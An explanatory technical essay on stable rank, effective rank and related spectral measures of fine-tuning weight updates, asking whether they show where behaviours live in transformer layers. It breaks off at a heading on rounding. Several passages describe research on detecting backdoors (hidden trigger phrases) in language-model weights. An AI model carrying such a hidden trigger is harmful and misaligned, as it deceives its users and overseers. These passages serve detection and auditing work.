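# Spectral statistics of weight updates as a guide to where behaviours live in a neural network

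## What is a weight update, and what does it mean for a behaviour to live in a layer?

Fine-tuning is a second, usually much shorter, round of training that gives an existing neural network a new skill, style or habit. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight update. Researchers who calculate this update for language models often summarise it with one or two numbers per layer, computed from its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of several independent directions. Some treat these numbers as a map of where in the network the new behaviour is located.

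Using weight updates to locate behaviours in a network is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. To judge how well spectral statistics locate behaviours, we need some idea of what a weight update consists of and what it could mean for a behaviour to live in a layer.

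### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as a "residual stream". Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have added so far. What layer 4 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

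A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens each token draws on, the value matrix determines what information is carried over, and the output matrix adds it to the stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. The MLP processes each token separately. In most current models, it has a gate matrix and an up matrix, which expand the token's vector into a larger set of neurons, and a down matrix, which brings the result back to the width of the stream.

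That makes seven matrices per layer. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, counts 168 of them in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and 252 in Qwen3-8B. Any statement about "the update in layer 12" therefore summarizes seven updates, unless it specifies one kind of matrix.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

For each matrix, the weight update ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the same matrix before fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that if the matrix receives an activation a (an internal vector that the network computes while it runs), its output changes by ΔW·a. This formula assumes that fine-tuning hasn't changed a. But fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers too, so a later layer can produce quite different outputs even if its own ΔW is zero.

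Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The common alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the resources fine-tuning needs. LoRA freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million free entries, while LoRA trains 131,072 if B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, with 4 columns in B and 4 rows in A, and cut the stored result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

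LoRA was based on the hypothesis that the change a task calls for has a low "intrinsic rank", where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. Experiments supported this, showing that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. But whoever trains a LoRA update limits its rank by choosing the width of B and A, so finding a low rank in the update only recovers that setting. Updates from full fine-tuning have no such cap, and Altaf notes that they are, strictly speaking, full rank.

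### Singular values and energy

Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction, produces one output direction, and has a strength called its singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

An update with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the input (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 5). Both inputs have length one, and they are at right angles to each other. They are the singular directions on the input side, the outputs point along the singular directions on the output side, and the singular values are 10 and 5. Every other input is a mixture of these two, and its output is the same mixture of their outputs.

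The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sum itself is called the energy, here 36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125. The squared singular values add up to the same total, 100 + 25, so the stronger direction has 80 per cent of the energy and the weaker has 20 per cent. Dropping the weaker piece leaves a matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), which is the closest rank-one matrix to the original in Frobenius norm.

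Real updates spread their energy far more widely. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the strongest direction of each update held on average 4.2 per cent of the update's energy, and hundreds of weaker directions held the rest.

The size of an update and its spread are separate properties. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) measure size by dividing the Frobenius norm of the update by that of the original matrix. In Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, this relative change was 0.055 in the attention matrices after fine-tuning at the original resolution and 0.218 after adaptation to a finer grid. For spread they use a rank measure, as most such studies do. Stable rank, effective rank and similar measures are different formulas applied to the same singular values, and none depends on the size of the update. Altaf describes the usual interpretation,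 which is that a low rank suggests a small, targeted change and a full rank suggests a diffuse one.

### Three meanings of location

Someone who says that a fine-tuned behaviour lives in layer 12 may mean that fine-tuning changed that layer's weights more than any other layer's. Checking this requires only the weights from before and after fine-tuning and some arithmetic.

They may instead be talking about what the change does. The update in layer 12 is necessary for the behaviour if undoing only that update removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding only that update to the original model produces it. Both tests require building and running a hybrid model, as in weight grafting, which copies selected weights from one model into another.

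Or they may mean the signal that drives the behaviour at run time. While the model processes a prompt, the stream at layer 12 carries a pattern that a researcher can read with a simple classifier, or overwrite to change what the model does, as in activation patching. Overwriting gives much stronger evidence, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

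An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A 24-layer model can already write verse on request. Its owner fine-tunes it on conversations in which every reply is a numbered list, and the reply also rhymes whenever the user mentions a harbour. Training modestly changes layer 4, which now responds to the word "harbour" by adding to the stream the same "verse wanted" signal that a request for a poem would produce. Layer 12 hardly changes. It contains an attention head that already copied such signals from the user's words to the start of the reply. Layer 21 changes a great deal to turn every reply into a numbered list.

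Where the rhyming appears to live depends on what is measured. The largest weight change is in layer 21, but the rhyming depends on the update in layer 4. Restoring the old weights there stops the rhymes, and copying the new ones into the original model produces them. At the position where the reply begins, the signal is first detectable after layer 12, and overwriting it at that point can switch the rhymes on and off. All of these measurements are correct, but an auditor who relied on the size of the weight change would study layer 21, which makes lists.

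Real models show similar splits, though they are seldom as clean. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that in the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, an open model family, the size of the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Their other experiments gave better results for the middle layers. Swapping blocks of layers between the original and the fine-tuned model lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 0.001 for the first fifth of the layers and 0.002 for the last fifth, and raised them by 0.003 for the middle. These differences are too small to be conclusive. The difference was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model, where LoRA confined to one inner block out of five scored 0.375 on school mathematics problems, against 0.28 for LoRA spread over all layers. But this result is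 about where new training works best, which need not be where an existing update has its effect.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Weight Patching* (2026) that a component can look decisive at run time merely because its own weights gather or amplify what earlier components produced. They copied the weights of single attention heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and measured how far each copy moved the base model's internal state towards the one associated with following instructions. The weights that moved the state furthest tended to be in shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed the signal, and later modules turned it into a response.

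In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had learned in its original training. They garbled the subject of a sentence, restored the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far this brought back the right answer. Then they rewrote each fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8, so knowing where a fact showed up at run time was almost no help in deciding where to change it. This may not hold for all models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and reports a correlation across layers between tracing and editing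 success of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

Editing one part of a network can be sufficient to change a behaviour even when editing other parts would work as well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to locate truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An optimised edit at 16 heads singled out by classifiers worked about as well as tuning the whole model for truthfulness, but 16 heads picked at random often did just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient alone.

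A test of necessity can also miss layers that contribute to a behaviour when the network has more than one way to produce it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied models with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that switches on unwanted behaviour. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. A component can also pass a test of necessity or sufficiency without passing the other. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that knocking out components identifies which are necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

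### Why people want an answer from the weights alone

Every causal test needs prompts that trigger the behaviour, so the tester must already know roughly what the behaviour is, and often nobody does. Developers are far more willing to publish a model's weights than its training data, and Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 published fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone by July 2025. Methods that study activations can find only what the chosen inputs trigger, and a backdoor is designed not to activate on ordinary inputs.

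*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) addresses public repositories of LoRA updates, where a screener may face thousands of files without knowing what trigger to look for. Khilar adds that running a suspect model is itself a security risk, because the model may misbehave on an input no one has guessed.

Knowing where a behaviour lives, in particular, would help with repair and training. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) tries to recover abilities that fine-tuning damaged, without retraining, by splitting each update into a low-rank part that it treats as signal and a remainder that it treats as noise. Zhao and colleagues chose their middle layers by trial and suggest, as a next step, a metric that could pick them without training.

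All these comparisons need the original model or, for LoRA, the update as a separate file. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also calibrated their detector on 500 labelled examples per model family, and Khilar used a handful of harmless fine-tunes and one run of the trusted original. Detecting a behaviour is easier than locating it. Khilar could read part of the trigger phrase from the early layers of a model, but when Khilar restored every weight the method had examined, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of prompts containing the trigger.

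A layer profile plots one statistic of the update against depth, so it might help locate a behaviour as well as detect it. In the harbour example, a profile of size fails because the changes for the numbered lists are much larger than those for the rhymes. A profile of some rank measure might do better, since the change in layer 4 is small but could be unusually concentrated, and a measure that ignores size might pick it out. Researchers can test this by ranking the layers of real models by such a statistic, ranking them again by how much of the behaviour appears or disappears when their updates are transplanted or undone, and checking whether the two rankings agree.

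## What do stable rank, effective rank and singular value entropy measure?

A layer profile needs one number for each matrix, but even in a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B, most matrices have 896 singular values. The ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, helps little because updates from full fine-tuning have full rank. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, also point out that a tiny change to a matrix's entries can change its rank. Researchers therefore use measures that give less weight to directions with small singular values. These measures can differ by a factor of fifty for the same matrix.

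Suppose, for example, that a 100 × 100 weight update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine singular values of 1. Its energy is 10² + 99 × 1² = 199. The strongest direction holds 100/199 of the energy (50.3 per cent), and each of the others holds about 0.5 per cent. In the formulas below, σ₁ is the largest singular value, σᵢ is the i-th largest, and pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) is the share of the energy in direction i.

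### Counting directions

The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least a fixed fraction of the largest one. Altaf uses one per cent, counting every σᵢ ≥ 0.01σ₁. In the invented update, that cutoff is 0.1, so the count includes all 100 singular values. With any cutoff above 10 per cent, the count would be 1.

The singular values of real updates don't drop this abruptly, but the count still depends heavily on the cutoff. When Altaf fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, another small open model, on instructions, the count was 95 per cent of full rank with a cutoff of 1 per cent, 76 per cent with a cutoff of 5 per cent, and 46 per cent with a cutoff of 10 per cent. Software may also set the cutoff by default. Ipsen and Saibaba note that MATLAB's default depends on the size of the matrix and the precision of the arithmetic. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in double precision, it is less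 than a trillionth of the largest singular value, which excludes almost nothing.

The 90 per cent energy rank is the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9. Ninety per cent of the total energy of 199 is 179.1. The strongest direction supplies 100 and the others supply 1 each, so 80 others are needed and the energy rank is 81. The 90 per cent cutoff is a convention too, and a 50 per cent cutoff would give a rank of 1.

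### Singular value entropy and effective rank

Effective rank needs no cutoff. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli address signal-processing problems in which an engineer adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank stays constant and then jumps, which gives an optimisation algorithm no gradient to follow, so Roy and Vetterli replace it with a quantity that varies smoothly.

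Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives fractions qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) that add up to one, like probabilities. The singular value entropy is the Shannon entropy of these fractions, H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ. It is zero if a single direction has all the strength, and ln k if k directions share the strength equally. The effective rank, exp(H), converts the entropy into a number of directions, so it is k for k equal directions.

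In the invented update, the singular values add up to 109. The strongest direction accounts for 10/109 of that total, or 0.092, and each of the others accounts for 1/109, or 0.0092. The entropy is 4.48, so the effective rank is e^4.48, or 88. Some authors measure entropy in bits, which gives 6.46 for the same spectrum, but the effective rank is still 88 because it is then calculated as 2^6.46.

Entropy and effective rank always put matrices in the same order, but they scale the differences between them differently. The highest possible entropy for a 100 × 100 matrix is ln 100, or 4.61. The invented update reaches 97 per cent of the maximum on entropy but only 88 per cent on effective rank. This difference in scale alone will usually make a layer profile of entropy look flatter than one of effective rank.

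The choice of fractions matters much more. Roy and Vetterli use each singular value's share of the sum, but one can also take the entropy of the energy shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For the invented update this entropy is 2.98, and its exponential is 19.7, compared with 88 under Roy and Vetterli's definition. Squaring the singular values gives more weight to the strongest direction, which has 9 per cent of the sum of the singular values but half of the energy.

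### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio is 1 / Σ pᵢ². For the invented update, the strongest direction contributes 0.2525 to the sum and the other ninety-nine add a total of 0.0025, so the ratio is 1/0.255, or 3.9.

Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, or 1/p₁. Here it is 199/100 = 1.99. Rudelson and Vershynin (2007), in *Sampling from Large Matrices*, used stable rank to study matrices too large for a computer's memory. They proved that the number of randomly chosen rows needed to approximate such a matrix grows roughly as r log r, where r is the stable rank, regardless of the matrix's size.

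Stable rank also reflects how an update's response to typical inputs compares with its strongest response. For an input of length one in a random direction, the squared length of the invented update's output averages 1.99. The most favourable input of the same length produces 100. A low stable rank therefore means that the update responds far more strongly to one input direction than to most others.

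Stable rank is "stable" under small changes to a matrix's entries, but removing a strong direction can change it greatly. Without its strongest direction, the invented update consists of ninety-nine equal directions, and its stable rank rises from 1.99 to 99, while its effective rank rises only from 88 to 99. Ipsen and Saibaba use matrices of this form to show that deleting a column can raise the stable rank, though it never raises the ordinary rank. One head of an attention matrix may therefore have a higher stable rank than the whole matrix.

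The stable rank of a sum of matrices can differ greatly from the sum of their stable ranks. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 1.99. Adding a matrix that cancels the strongest direction raises the stable rank to 99, although the added matrix has a stable rank of only 1. So if fine-tuning teaches two behaviours at once, the stable rank of the combined update may be far from the total for the two parts.

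### The Rényi family

Several of these formulas are versions of a single one. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for researchers in psychology, derives them from a general form of entropy due to Alfréd Rényi. Altaf applies the same idea to weight updates. The Rényi rank of order α is

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

If k directions each hold 1/k of the energy, the sum is k × k^(−α) = k^(1−α), and the outer exponent turns this back into k. So the ranks of all orders agree on a flat spectrum. On an uneven one, the order determines how much the strongest directions count:

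- At order 0, every nonzero share contributes 1 to the sum, and the result is the ordinary rank. The threshold count is this with a cutoff.
- At order 1, the formula as written would divide by zero, but as α approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the energy entropy.
- At order 2, the result is 1 / Σ pᵢ², the participation ratio.
- As α grows towards infinity, the largest share swamps all the others, and the result approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank.

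In the invented update, the strongest direction makes up 1 per cent of the sum Σ pᵢ^α at order 0, 50 per cent at order 1 and 99 per cent at order 2. Effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values, and the 90 per cent energy rank are related to this family of measures but do not belong to it.

Altaf also warns about comparing the results. For any matrix, R_α never increases as α rises, so an update's stable rank is expected to be lower than its participation ratio. The size of the gap depends on the spectrum, as three cases show. The middle case, in which each singular value is half the one before, comes from Ipsen and Saibaba.

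| Measure | 10, then ninety-nine 1s | 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, 100 in all | 10, 9.95, then zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Threshold count, 1 per cent cutoff | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 88 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 per cent energy rank | 81 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential of energy entropy | 19.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Stable rank | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.99 |

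The matrices in the first and last columns have the same stable rank, although one uses a hundred directions and the other uses two. For this reason, Del Giudice considers the infinite-order measure too insensitive for most practical purposes and prefers order 1 for general use. That advice concerns survey data, where every dimension of variation may matter. Someone who suspects that fine-tuning installed a single strong direction might reasonably want a measure of that direction alone.

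Del Giudice also cautions against treating such a number as a description of the data's shape. The invented update has a participation ratio of 3.9, but it does not have four important directions. Its four strongest directions together hold only 52 per cent of the energy, barely more than the first holds alone.

### How an update can be both high-rank and concentrated

A weight update can be nearly full rank and strongly concentrated at the same time. In the invented update, all one hundred directions pass the 1 per cent cutoff, and one of them has half of the energy. Published reports of nearly full rank in fine-tuning updates therefore don't necessarily contradict reports of strong concentration.

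In a real update, from Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold count was 0.97 of its maximum, the effective rank 0.82, the 90 per cent energy rank 0.54, the participation ratio 0.38 and the stable rank 0.10, averaged over all matrices. Whether any of these is high or low depends on the value for a random matrix of the same shape. A few strong directions pull the stable rank down, while a long tail of weak ones keeps the threshold count high and holds most of the energy. Unlike the invented update, this one has several strong directions, so when Altaf removed the strongest from each matrix, the average stable rank rose only from 0.097 to 0.126.

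LoRA updates also concentrate most of their energy in fewer directions than their rank allows. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained LoRA updates for two sizes of the language model RoBERTa, raising the permitted rank from 1 to the full dimension of the layer. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the permitted rank and stayed within a narrow range.

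### One name, several formulas

Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which formula each name refers to. Del Giudice complains that the literature is scattered across disciplines and "marred by confusing terminology", and research on weight updates has the same problem.

"Effective rank" is the most ambiguous term, because it is used for at least three formulas. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chess produced weight changes in a 14-billion-parameter language model with a mean effective rank of 2.5 out of a possible 32, using the participation ratio as the formula. Roy and Vetterli's formula never gives a lower value than the participation ratio for the same matrix, and it can give a far higher one. For the invented update, it gives 88 instead of 3.9. Ipsen and Saibaba mention that some authors also use "effective rank" for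 stable rank, which is 1.99 for this update.

Rudelson and Vershynin call stable rank the "numerical rank", but in numerical software that name usually means the number of singular values above a threshold. "Intrinsic dimension" also has at least two meanings. Ipsen and Saibaba define it for positive semidefinite matrices as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, so the intrinsic dimension of ΔWᵀΔW is the stable rank of ΔW. Del Giudice uses "intrinsic dimensionality" to mean the smallest number of variables that can describe the important features of a dataset.

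Some of the confusion comes from applying Roy and Vetterli's measure, which works on any matrix, to different objects. The singular values of a covariance matrix, which records how variables vary together, are already variances, a kind of energy, whereas those of a weight update are the square roots of the energies. As a result, the invented update has an effective rank of 88 when computed from ΔW and 19.7 when computed from ΔWᵀΔW.

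Authors also differ on whether to measure the update, ΔW, or the whole weight matrix, W + ΔW. Awofeso and colleagues report the stable rank of both. When the update is small, the stable rank of W + ΔW mostly describes the original weights.

### What the formulas leave out

All these measures disregard scale, so a matrix that fine-tuning barely touched can have the same stable rank as one that it rewrote.

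These measures also leave out direction, because they use only the singular values. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, construct weight updates that imitate the effect of putting worked examples in a prompt, and interpret each update's output directions as the directions in which it steers the model. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating a matrix does not change its effective rank, and the same is true of the other measures. An update that responds to the word "harbour" and one that responds to "mountain" can therefore have identical spectra, which limits what these measures can show about behaviour.

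Stretching a matrix, unlike rotating it, can change these measures. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can push the stable rank up to its maximum or down to its minimum. Such stretching can arise in practice because transformers usually multiply activations by learned scale factors just before a weight matrix. An analyst can fold those factors into the matrix without changing what the network computes, but this changes the update's singular values.

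### From matrices to a layer profile

To compare matrices of different shapes, researchers often divide a rank measure by the maximum possible rank, which is the length of the matrix's shorter side. Turkoglu and colleagues do this with effective rank and call the result the Effective Rank of Adaptation. For a profile of one kind of matrix across layers, such as the query matrices, the division usually changes only the scale of the curve, because these matrices normally have the same shape in every layer.

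Dividing stable rank by its maximum can reverse the order of updates to matrices of different sizes. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the query matrix is 896 × 896 and the key matrix is 128 × 896. After Altaf's instruction tuning, the stable rank of the query update averaged 0.032 of the maximum and that of the key update 0.064, so the key update looks twice as spread out. Multiplying by the maximum gives stable ranks of about 29 for the query update and 8 for the key update, which makes the query update 3.5 times as spread out. Both comparisons are legitimate, since the first concerns the fraction of available directions and the second concerns their number.

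The average across the seven kinds of matrix depends on whether one uses the fractions or the stable ranks themselves. The value matrix had the highest fraction, 0.251, and contributes 37 per cent of the average fraction but only 9 per cent of the average stable rank, which the down matrix influences most. Two researchers could therefore correctly compute different layer profiles from the same singular values.

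Averaging can also hide an unusual update. Suppose that in the model that rhymes about harbours, the new behaviour depends on the down matrix of layer 4. That matrix's update has an effective rank of 0.1 times the maximum, and every other update in the model has 0.8. Layer 4 stands out in a profile of down matrices. In a profile that averages all seven matrices in each layer, layer 4 has 0.7 and the other layers have 0.8, and a reader could easily mistake the dip for ordinary variation. Turkoglu and colleagues average attention and MLP matrices separately. The MLP updates had the higher effective rank in all 38 combinations of model and dataset that they tested.

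Averaging the stable ranks of several matrices also gives a different result from averaging the share of energy in each matrix's strongest direction. Two matrices with stable ranks of 4 and 100 have an average stable rank of 52. Their strongest directions hold 25 per cent and 1 per cent of the energy, an average of 13 per cent, which corresponds to a stable rank of 7.7.

For a LoRA update, the natural maximum for the participation ratio is the cap on the update's rank, not the matrix's full dimension. Kshirsagar's weight change is the difference between two LoRA updates of rank 16, so it has at most 32 nonzero singular values, and a participation ratio of 2.5 is 8 per cent of that maximum. For a matrix whose shorter side is 5,120, dividing by the full dimension would give 0.05 per cent, but the change would look that concentrated mostly because its rank is capped.

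### Measures of size

Rank measures ignore scale, so a profile of how widely updates are spread across singular directions needs a profile of their size beside it. Size can be measured by the relative Frobenius change, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, which Turkoglu and colleagues used for Aurora. This ratio has no upper limit. When they trained CROMA, a model for satellite images, to recognise crops from a series of images, the ratio for its attention matrices was 1.33, meaning the update was larger than the original weights.

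Updates of very different size can have almost the same effective rank, so a profile of effective rank alone would not distinguish them. On a task of finding marine pollutants in satellite images, CROMA's attention matrices had a relative change of 0.452 and an effective rank of 0.466 of the maximum. TerraMind, another satellite-image model, had a relative change of 0.195 and an effective rank of 0.459 of the maximum.

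A layer's share of total energy is the energy of all the updates in that layer divided by the energy of all the updates in the model. One can compute the same share for each kind of matrix. In Kshirsagar's chess model, the gate matrices held 56.5 per cent of the energy of the change, the up matrices 18.7 per cent, the down matrices 10.9 per cent and the four kinds of attention matrix 13.8 per cent combined. Some of the imbalance between MLP and attention may arise because the MLP matrices are larger and so have more entries to change. But the gate, up and down matrices all have the same number of entries, so size cannot explain why the gate matrices changed so much more than the other two.

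Energy is the norm squared, so shares of energy exaggerate differences compared with shares of the norm. If two layers have updates with norms of 3 and 1, the larger has 75 per cent of the summed norm and 90 per cent of the energy. For each layer, Kshirsagar reports the sum of the norms of its seven updates. These sums vary by less than a factor of two across the 40 layers, from 0.073 to 0.131, and the highest is in layer 38. The largest change to any single matrix is to the down matrix in layer 19, so where the weights changed most depends on whether layers or matrices are compared.

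## How much of a reading comes from noise, rounding and training mechanics?

Altaf measured the instruction-tuning update in Qwen2.5-0.5B and found it nearly full rank by the threshold count but highly concentrated by stable rank. Both readings are hard to interpret without knowing what the same measure gives for a matrix of pure noise, which depends on the matrix's shape. The number format, the fine-tuning method and the optimiser can also change a reading.

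### The spectrum of a random matrix

Take an m × n matrix whose entries are independent random draws with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its energy is the sum of mn squared entries, so it is close to mns². Its largest singular value is close to s(√m + √n). Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives the stable rank of noise:

mn / (√m + √n)².

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of 4,096² / 128² = 1,024, a quarter of the maximum. For a 4,096 × 1,024 noise matrix it is 455, which is 44 per cent of the maximum. The square matrix looks more than twice as spread out by raw stable rank, but the narrow one looks almost twice as spread out by share of the maximum. Comparing matrices of different shapes therefore requires the noise value for each shape.

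The formula follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) introduces to describe the spectra of large random covariance matrices. Under this law, the squared singular values of a noise matrix fill a band from s²(√m − √n)² to s²(√m + √n)². In a square matrix the band starts at zero, so even pure noise has some directions far stronger than others. In a long, thin matrix the band is narrow, so the singular values are similar. Other rank measures depend on shape for the same reason. For example, the participation ratio of noise is close to mn/(m + n), which is 50 per cent of the maximum for the square matrix above and 80 per cent for the narrow one.

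The stable ranks of Altaf's key and query updates were 0.064 and 0.032 of the maximum, but almost all of that difference came from the shapes of the matrices. Noise in those two shapes gives 0.536 and 0.252, and dividing each update's figure by its noise value gives 0.12 and 0.13. The value matrix has the same shape as the key matrix, but its update reached 0.251, or 47 per cent of the noise value, so it was more spread out than the rest even after allowing for shape.

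The upper edge of the band can also be used to test single directions, since noise almost never produces a singular value above it. *Spectral Unforgetting* treats a fine-tuning update as a few of these large singular values, called spikes, plus a noisy bulk. It scores how closely a matrix resembles noise by the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its singular values and the one the law predicts.

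A direction below the edge can still be real. A single real direction added to an n × n noise matrix produces a singular value above the edge only if its strength exceeds s√n, half the largest singular value of the noise. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, which uses a noise edge to sort the directions of an optimiser's steps, cautions that the edge does not separate signal from noise exactly and does not justify discarding the directions below it.

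### Nearly full rank and far from noise

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on 10,000 instruction examples. Three passes over the data came to just over five million tokens for each model. For the noise baseline, Altaf subtracted one random initialisation of the same model from another, which gives a noise matrix of the same shape as each weight matrix. The table shows averages over all attention and MLP matrices, as shares of the maximum. The gap is how far the update falls below noise, as a percentage of the noise value.

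| Measure | Qwen update | Qwen noise | Gap | SmolLM2 update | SmolLM2 noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, 1 per cent cutoff | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.951 | 0.996 | 5% |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.755 | 0.908 | 17% |
| 90 per cent energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.439 | 0.659 | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.145 | 0.668 | 78% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.025 | 0.354 | 93% |

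The updates are almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count, but 4.5 and 14 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Altaf presents this more as a warning than a discovery, because any spectrum with a few strong directions will look further from noise on measures that give those directions more weight. Raising the threshold count's cutoff from 1 to 10 per cent also widens the Qwen gap on that measure from 2 to 18 per cent.

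The best-known reports of high-rank updates used measures from the upper half of this table. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and computed the 90 per cent energy rank. In the one 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix they show in detail, the original weights needed about half of the directions to reach 90 per cent of the energy, and the update's spectrum looked similar. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, noise in a matrix of that shape needs 51 per cent of the directions, so this measure could hardly have distinguished the update from noise. They also found that adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix produced much the same spectrum as fine-tuning it, and concluded that the fine-tuned spectra were not extraordinary.

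They caution that full fine-tuning may arrive at a high-rank update even where a low-rank one would do, and that reconstructing an update may take more directions than performing the task. Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, also found that full fine-tuning updates in gemma-2b and mistral-7b were not generally low-rank. They suggest that LoRA works because it limits how much a model can change, and that the low rank itself may not matter.

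*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. In the four models whose rank is reported, the updates had between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum rank. Yet across ten models, between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. Both can be true because an update can have full rank while changing few weights. For example, an update that changes a single weight in each row and each column of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has full rank but changes only 4,096 of 16.8 million weights. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that the changed weights span almost the whole space available to each matrix, but almost any random selection of as many weights would also span it.

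### Why beating the noise baseline is not enough

Noise is the least structured comparison, and most matrices from a trained network are more concentrated than noise. The original weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B have an average stable rank of 0.178 of the maximum, also well below the noise value of 0.436. The instruction-tuning update is more concentrated than those weights on average, but slightly less concentrated in the down matrices, where the update has 0.139 and the original weights have 0.135.

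Altaf found a more troubling case by accident. The instruction-tuned release of OLMo 2 1B was not trained from the main release of the base model. The cosine similarity between their weights is 0.00, when it would be close to 1 for a parent and child. Subtracting one from the other still gives a matrix with a stable rank of 0.077, against 0.080 for the update from the true parent and 0.336 for noise. Anyone who used the main base release would therefore have got a plausible layer profile from a difference that wasn't a training update. Computing the cosine similarity first takes almost no effort and catches the mistake.

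Across thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, the threshold count was 91 to 99 per cent of the maximum, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. Every update had directions above the noise edge, from an average of 22 per matrix in the official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to 243 in Qwen3-8B. So the general pattern of a few strong directions and a long tail holds well beyond Altaf's small runs.

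The amount of concentration is much less consistent. The official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.280, almost three times the 0.097 of Altaf's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. The official model had far more training on more varied data, but Altaf does not know which difference matters.

### What rounding does to a small update

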